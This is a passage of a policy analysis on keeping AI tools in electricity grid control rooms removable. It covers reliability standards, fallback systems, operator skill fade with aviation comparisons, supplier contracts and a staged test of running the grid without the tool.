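This rule requires a working fallback, with a deadline and a regular test. It guards against the loss of the control centre, for instance in a fire, but not against bad software. The backup has to provide the functions that the main centre needs to comply with the standards, and the easiest way to do that is to install the same programs. If an AI tool gives bad advice in the main control room, a copy in the backup will probably give the same advice. Staff could pass every annual test and never have to work without the tool.

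The training standard PER-005 requires each organisation to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, review the list every year and train its control-room operators to carry out those tasks. The organisation must verify at least once that each operator can perform their assigned tasks, and again within six months of adding or changing a task.

Whether operators keep their manual skills depends on how the organisation writes its task list. Suppose an AI tool takes over a listed task, "choose which reserves to activate". The organisation could keep the task on the list and continue to train people for it, or replace it with "check the tool's choice of reserves" and verify that operators can do the checking. Either approach could comply with the standard, but after ten years only an organisation that took the first could go back to manual work.

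Verifying a task once is also a weak safeguard against fading skills, as the airline pilots' trouble with radio navigation suggests. NERC is stricter about restoring the grid after a blackout, and its standard EOP-005 requires yearly training for it. Regulators therefore already accept that operators need regular practice at rare tasks, but they apply this to blackouts and not to removing software.

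Reliability standards can also make it harder to switch a tool off. Standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that the state of the grid, including the effects of possible failures, is assessed at least every 30 minutes. Suppose an AI system performs this check and proves unreliable. If the operator disables the AI without a replacement, it will break the standard within half an hour. If the operator keeps using the AI, it may appear to comply until the AI misses something important. The operator therefore needs a conventional N-1 check ready to run before it can lawfully stop using the AI.

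### Would a power to stop be enough?

An off switch is enough for a tool that operators can do without, such as GridOptions. It may also be worth using in an emergency, whatever the consequences, for example if a tool starts opening circuit breakers at random. Deciding whether to switch a tool off is harder when it does moderate harm but does work that nobody else can do.

The earlier numerical example can show how much difference a fallback makes to a regulator. In year ten, the faulty tool costs the grid operator 30 a year more than manual work and does 60 a year of harm to the public, so removing it would save society 90 a year. Without a fallback, removal costs 300. An order to remove the tool is then worth giving only if the tool would otherwise stay in service for more than

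300 / 90 = 3.3 years

If the operator has maintained a fallback, removal costs 60, and ordering it is worthwhile if the tool would otherwise stay for more than eight months. The regulator has the same legal power with or without a fallback. But if the operator planned to retire the tool in three years anyway, a sensible regulator would order its removal only if there was a fallback.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the closest real example. It took 220 days, despite an order to stop immediately and even though the Pentagon had other models to switch to. A grid operator with no replacement could not maintain the power supply for that long without its AI tool, so the authorities would almost certainly have to let it keep using the tool for a time.

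However, a power to stop could lead firms to build the ability to manage without the tool. A firm that expects an order has a reason to prepare for it. In the example, a firm that never expected an order would pay 50 for upkeep only if it put the chance of a fault above 56%. Now suppose it is certain that the regulator would order removal after any fault. Without a fallback, the firm would pay 300 to save 150 and lose 150. With one, it would pay 60 to save 150 and gain 90. The fallback is now worth 240 to the firm if there is a fault, and the threshold falls to

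50 / 240 = 21%

This threshold is the same as society's, so in this example a fully credible power to stop the system would remove the conflict between the firm and the public, even if no law mentioned fallbacks.

The threat of an order is weaker if the firm doubts that the regulator will issue one. If the firm expects the regulator to act on only one fault in five, an order would cost it 30 on average, and the fallback is worth 90 + 30, or 120. The threshold is then 42%, not far below the original 56%. The firm also knows that an order is harder to justify when removal costs 300 than when it costs 60, so letting its fallback decay makes an order less likely. If the regulator would let the firm recover the 300 from its customers, the firm has little reason to prepare even for an order it considers certain.

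A direct duty to maintain a fallback, such as the one in Montana's first draft, avoids this problem because it applies before anything goes wrong, but it is harder to enforce. An inspector can test a switch in a minute by pressing it and checking that the software stops. To test the fallback, the inspector has to watch the control room run without the tool until a difficult day occurs, and the grid operator has to accept the cost and risk of the trial while the tool is still working well.

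## What keeps a system removable, and at what price?

A grid operator can check whether it could manage without an AI tool before any inspector asks. It can also keep staff in practice, maintain simpler software, work with a second supplier and negotiate exit terms before signing a contract. These measures all cost money while the tool is working well. Airlines have long kept people in practice alongside automation. For the other measures, the main guides are official advice, a US law on simpler grid controls, and the removals in Britain and at the Pentagon.

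### What nine government agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partners from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The guidance is voluntary, but it calls for a fallback more directly than the EU AI Act does. It says companies should ensure that any process using AI can "revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. Their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and they should keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them.

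The agencies also tell companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance if the AI's results become too poor. This is good advice because managers can agree on a threshold before anyone has a failing project to defend.

The guidance tells companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them. Large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. CISA and its partners also expect oversight to keep people trained for emergencies. That is plausible if people work out for themselves what should happen, but someone who keeps approving good recommendations gets little practice at making those decisions.

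The guidance warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. It mostly recommends writing clear procedures and teaching staff to judge the AI's output, for example by comparing it with voltage readings or other sensor data. It doesn't say how often staff should practise working without the AI.

A worked example in the guidance has the same gap. A fictional company considers an AI system that predicts generator failures, and will count it a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. The company could meet all three targets while its staff forgot how to recognise a failing generator. To detect that loss of skill, it would need another target, such as the share of failures that staff can predict without the AI.

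### How airlines keep pilots in practice

US rules require airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in training, including slow flight, instrument departures and arrivals, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Everyday practice is only recommended. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on passenger flights, at least periodically for a whole departure and arrival. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The guidance also advises pilots to practise with only some of the automation switched off.

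The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It warns that pilots know the standard exercises so well that good results may not reflect their real skill. Instructors should therefore include surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids.

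EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is more cautious about manual flying practice with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when to allow it. Airlines' policies in Europe range from full automation except at take-off and landing to switching automation off whenever possible below a certain altitude. According to Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), current rules don't specifically require manual practice more often than the yearly proficiency check.

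There is reasonable evidence that practice matters. *Flying the Needles* tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. This suggests that even hand-eye skills, which held up well in the Boeing 747 experiment, can fade with too little practice, though other differences between the two fleets could explain part of the gap.

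Asking people whether they practise is a poor substitute for testing them. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 pilots, about 75% of whom said they often practised basic instrument skills. In a simulator, the pilots' average grades on five manoeuvres were significantly below the FAA's standard.

It is harder to tell whether the regulators' advice works, because many airlines don't seem to follow it. *APATS 2025 Keynote Urges Manual Flying Skills Training*, from the aviation trade publisher Halldale, reports a survey in which 76% of airline respondents said their procedures did not encourage manual flying. One in five pilots practised only during training. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a separate survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Comments in that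 survey suggest that pilots avoid practice partly because airlines monitor flight data automatically, and pilots fear that a slightly untidy manual approach will show up in the data and count against them.

Control rooms also log everything their staff do. If managers use the results of practice sessions in performance reviews, control-room operators will have the same reason to leave the tool switched on.

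### What practice would cost a control room

Leonidov estimates how often pilots need to practise from a simple model of forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

R is the skill level, t is the time since the last practice and λ is how fast the skill fades. Leonidov treats 80% of the original level as the minimum. If a skill fades by 10% every three months, it reaches that minimum after a little over six months, so staff need to practise about twice a year. If it fades by 10% a month, they need to practise every two months.

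If each of a control room's 40 operators attends two eight-hour sessions a year, the training takes 640 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Six sessions each would take 1,920 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. The grid operator would also need a simulator and someone to write the exercises. These rates of forgetting are invented, and the model assumes that one session fully restores the skill. Still, the cost of refresher sessions looks modest either way.

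New operators need more training than veterans, because refresher sessions only help people who have already learned to work without the tool. In aviation, the FAA wants pilots to develop manual skills from the beginning of their training. If four new control-room operators join each year and each spends three months learning to work without the tool, the training takes 12 months of working time a year, or one full-time job. A grid operator under pressure to save money might cut this training first, since new staff can start work sooner without it and the loss of skill stays hidden until the veterans retire.

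Practice on the live grid can be far more expensive than practice in a simulator. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, an eight-hour shift without automatic correction costs 96,000 euros if the lines are full (200 MW for eight hours at 60 euros per MWh). The same shift on a quiet night costs almost nothing, but staff learn little because there is no congestion to manage.

Simulators let operators rehearse difficult days safely. Sunjoo Advani, whose firm ran the survey of just over 20 airlines, argues that simulators cannot replace real flights, which involve fatigue and surprise and build confidence. A sensible compromise for a control room would be to rehearse rare, dangerous situations in a simulator and do routine work without the tool on ordinary days. With an advisory tool like GridOptions, that might only mean hiding the dashboard for a shift.

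### A US law on simpler controls

After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews could restore power by hand because the equipment still allowed it. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) notes that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. A group of senators first proposed a law in response in 2016. Utility Dive quoted one of them, Angus King, on using "retro" technology, including procedures carried out by people, to isolate the grid's most important controls.

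Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, which utilities and manufacturers could choose to join. Participants were to look for new kinds of security weakness and evaluate three ways of protecting vital systems: analogue and other non-digital controls, single-purpose controls, and physical controls. The act authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, but gave no agency the power to issue new regulations.

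The published results of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force are mostly documents. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (June 2022) lists 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems, model designs for secure networks, a searchable guide to more than 75 standards and a national engineering strategy. Stakeholders from 35 organisations contributed. It lists no manual or analogue backup installed by a utility. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* says some of the products might still be drafts when the task force finished.

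Some of this work lasted. A widely used public catalogue of security weaknesses added three entries based on the new categories, and the Department of Energy later applied the engineering strategy with two national laboratories. The strategy encourages engineers to use a system's physical design, which could include simple non-digital controls, to limit the damage an attack can do. Utilities may also have tested such controls without the public knowing, because the act keeps the information they share with the government confidential.

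The act shows that lawmakers can see the value of manual control and still get little of it built, which could also happen with AI. The programme had $11.5 million, voluntary participation and no power to regulate, so it could study simpler controls but could hardly install them in the country's substations. The act was also a response to cyberattacks. A separate non-digital relay would protect equipment from a faulty AI system as well as from an attacker, but it could not plan the next day's switching.

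### Simpler software that runs every day

For planning and balancing, the more useful fallback is often a simpler program. It might use the fixed reserve settings that Britain's control room used before machine learning, or activate available offers from cheapest to most expensive. If nobody uses such a program, its model of the grid will lack new lines and power stations, its data connections will break and the people who understand it will leave.

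A grid operator can prevent this by running the simple program in the background every day and comparing its results with those of the AI tool. The comparison can also reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose the simple program would buy 108 units of control energy on an average day and the AI tool buys 100. If a fault makes the AI tool buy 105, the change may be invisible in a bill that rises and falls with the weather. But the tool's advantage over the simple program drops from 8 units to 3, which is much easier to see because both programs face the same weather.

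The fallback is therefore useful enough while the AI tool is in service to justify part of its upkeep. That upkeep mainly involves a few days of maintenance each month and making sure the simple program has its own data connections. If the program takes its forecasts from the AI tool, it will stop or go wrong when the tool does.

A simple program can also become inadequate without changing. If the grid operator loads its lines more heavily because it trusts the AI, a program designed for wider margins may find no safe solution. Daily comparison would reveal this too, because the simple program would start to fail on more days.

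### A second supplier and a replaceable model

A second supplier gives a grid operator a ready replacement. The Pentagon had one, but few control rooms do, and running two complete systems all the time is expensive. In the earlier numerical example, the tool saves 20 a year compared with manual work while it functions properly, but running a second system in parallel all year would cost an extra 20 and use up the entire saving. Running the second system for one month a year would cost less than 2 and still show whether it could take over.

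Having two suppliers protects a grid operator only if their tools fail for different reasons. If each tool has a 10% chance of a serious fault each year and the faults are independent, both are faulty in 1% of years. If half of the faults come from something the tools share, such as the same grid data or the same underlying AI model, both are faulty in at least 5% of years. A buyer should ask what each tool is built on before paying for a second one.

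The economics of switching costs also suggest that a second supplier won't reduce the total a customer pays. In the earlier two-period model, if a trained and tested alternative cuts the switching cost from 40 to 10, the prices change from 60 and almost 140 to 90 and almost 110, so the customer still pays about 200. But the customer now leaves once the tool's performance falls by 10 instead of 40, so it spends less time with a bad tool.

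A common interface makes it easier to switch systems. For a tool that buys control energy, the grid operator could specify the inputs (expected imbalance, available offers and network limits) and the output (a list of offers to activate). Any program that accepts those inputs and produces that output could then replace the tool, including the simple fallback. A separate check on safety limits should stay in place whichever program is running.

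The removal of Claude showed that swapping the model can be the easy part. An interface does little to keep a system removable if staff build tools that depend on how one model behaves. The grid operator can check for this dependence by connecting a different program to a test system once a year and recording how long it takes to get everything working. With a strict interface, the control room has to do without useful features that only one supplier offers.

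### What to put in the contract

The joint guidance lists terms that companies should seek from suppliers. Suppliers should explain where their products contain AI and where the models run. They should warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The contract should say how the supplier may use the customer's data and under what conditions the customer can disable AI features. CISA and its partners also suggest asking whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, which matters if the customer and supplier have a dispute.

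These terms help a grid operator notice a fault and disable the tool. To replace it, the operator needs further terms for the end of the contract:

- **Records.** The grid operator owns the log of what the tool received, what it recommended and what staff did, in a format that other software can read. A new supplier could use this to train and test a replacement.
- **Time.** The grid operator may keep running the existing version for a fixed period after the contract ends, even if the supplier has withdrawn the product. Britain's experience suggests that this period should be years rather than months.
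- **Help.** The supplier assists with the move at a price agreed at the start.
- **Comparison.** The grid operator may run rival products alongside the tool and share the results with its regulator.

The best time to ask for these terms is before signing, when suppliers are still competing for the contract. Each will probably raise the initial price, because it reduces what the supplier can earn from a captive customer later. A manager who compares only the first year's prices will tend to choose the contract that is hardest to leave. No contract helps much if the supplier goes bankrupt, unless the grid operator already has a copy of the software and people who can run it.

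### Should people or machines take over?

The joint guidance accepts either people or conventional automation as a fallback. People who work on grids disagree about which is realistic. King's "retro" proposal and the French researchers who designed an assistant for control-room operators both rely on people who can do the work. People don't share the AI's software flaws, and they can improvise in situations no designer foresaw.

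On the other side, engineers such as Jan Etzel of Stadtwerk am See doubt that people can still oversee local networks. Market rules also increasingly favour automation. Svensson describes Nordic transmission operators shortening the trading period from 60 minutes to 15, which raises the number of periods a day from 24 to 96. EU law also requires a new method for calculating how much power the network can carry between areas, in which algorithms replace rules of thumb. A grid operator could train its staff in those rules of thumb and still not be allowed to go back to using them.

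When a task must be finished within seconds or involves thousands of devices, the fallback should clearly be a machine rather than a person. Requiring human takeover for such tasks could even do harm, because a grid operator that can't meet the requirement may give up on preparing any fallback. Conventional automation is preferable to a second AI system, which may have similar flaws if it was trained on similar data.

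Even with a machine fallback, someone has to recognise that the AI is faulty and decide to switch. If the simpler program can't solve every problem, someone also has to choose between a higher bill, a smaller safety margin and cutting off customers. People who have never done the underlying work would find these decisions hard. Many control-room operators welcome more automation, but Svensson concluded that they need regular training to keep their manual skills.

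A realistic aim for most control rooms is for staff to be able to run the grid indefinitely with only conventional automation, at a cost the grid operator knows in advance. The TenneT operator who dealt with the overload already worked this way.

### A removal test in stages

A grid operator could test whether it has reached that aim by removing the tool in stages, as Britain's operator planned to do with its old balancing software. Before starting, it should list every program and team that uses the tool's results, record how well the control room performs with the tool, and write down the limits at which the test would end. It should also name one person who can stop the test at any time without asking the managers who bought the tool.

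| Stage | What happens | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Staff plan past days in a simulator without the tool | Cost, time taken and breaches of the N-1 rule | Staff overlook a breach or can't finish in time |
| 2. Shadow | Staff make live decisions on paper before they see the tool's answer | The same, plus how often the two disagree and who was right | Staff decisions would have broken a safety limit |
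| 3. Single shifts | Staff run quiet shifts, then busy ones, without seeing the tool's results | Alarms, requests for help and time needed to correct an overload | The supervisor has to step in |
| 4. A season | Staff work without the tool for about three months | Extra cost, overtime and whether decisions get worse | Cost or overtime passes the agreed limit |
| 5. Disconnection | Engineers cut the tool off from all other software, and the supplier's staff stay away | Which programs fail and how long repairs take | A vital program has no other source of data |

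In stages 3 and 4, the tool should keep running where only the test supervisor can see it. The supervisor can then restore it quickly and compare its choices with those of the staff. Neighbouring grid operators need to know about the test in advance. If the tool makes automatic corrections after faults, the grid operator also has to lower the flow on the affected lines beforehand.

The first stage is cheap, so it should include many days. If staff cope with all 20 days in a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 60 successful days, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Some days should be unusually difficult, and staff shouldn't know which ones are coming. People can do well in a familiar exercise without having the skill it is meant to test, as the FAA warns about pilots.

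The fourth stage has to be long because difficult days are rare. If one day in 20 is difficult, there is about a 21% chance that a month has none. A grid operator should therefore continue the stage until staff have dealt with a minimum number of difficult days, perhaps five, even if that takes longer than three months.

This is also the most expensive stage, because going without the tool for three months every five years gives up about 5% of its benefits. If the tool saves 36 million euros a year, as automatic correction does in the two-line example, each test costs about 9 million euros, or 1.8 million a year. A grid operator could reasonably skip this stage for a minor tool and repeat only the replays each year. For a tool that acts without approval every day, 5% seems a fair price for knowing whether operators can manage without it.

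The grid operator should report results separately for staff who joined after the tool arrived. Experienced staff can get a whole shift through the test, so a good average could hide that none of the newer staff can do the work. The grid operator also needs to repeat the test after it gives the tool new tasks or plans the network around it, because an earlier pass applies only to the control room and grid as they were then.

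If staff fail at any stage, the grid operator can restore the tool and spend the next months on training or a better fallback. The operator should also record how long staff need before they can pass, because this is the best available estimate of how long the control room would have to keep using the tool if it proved faulty.
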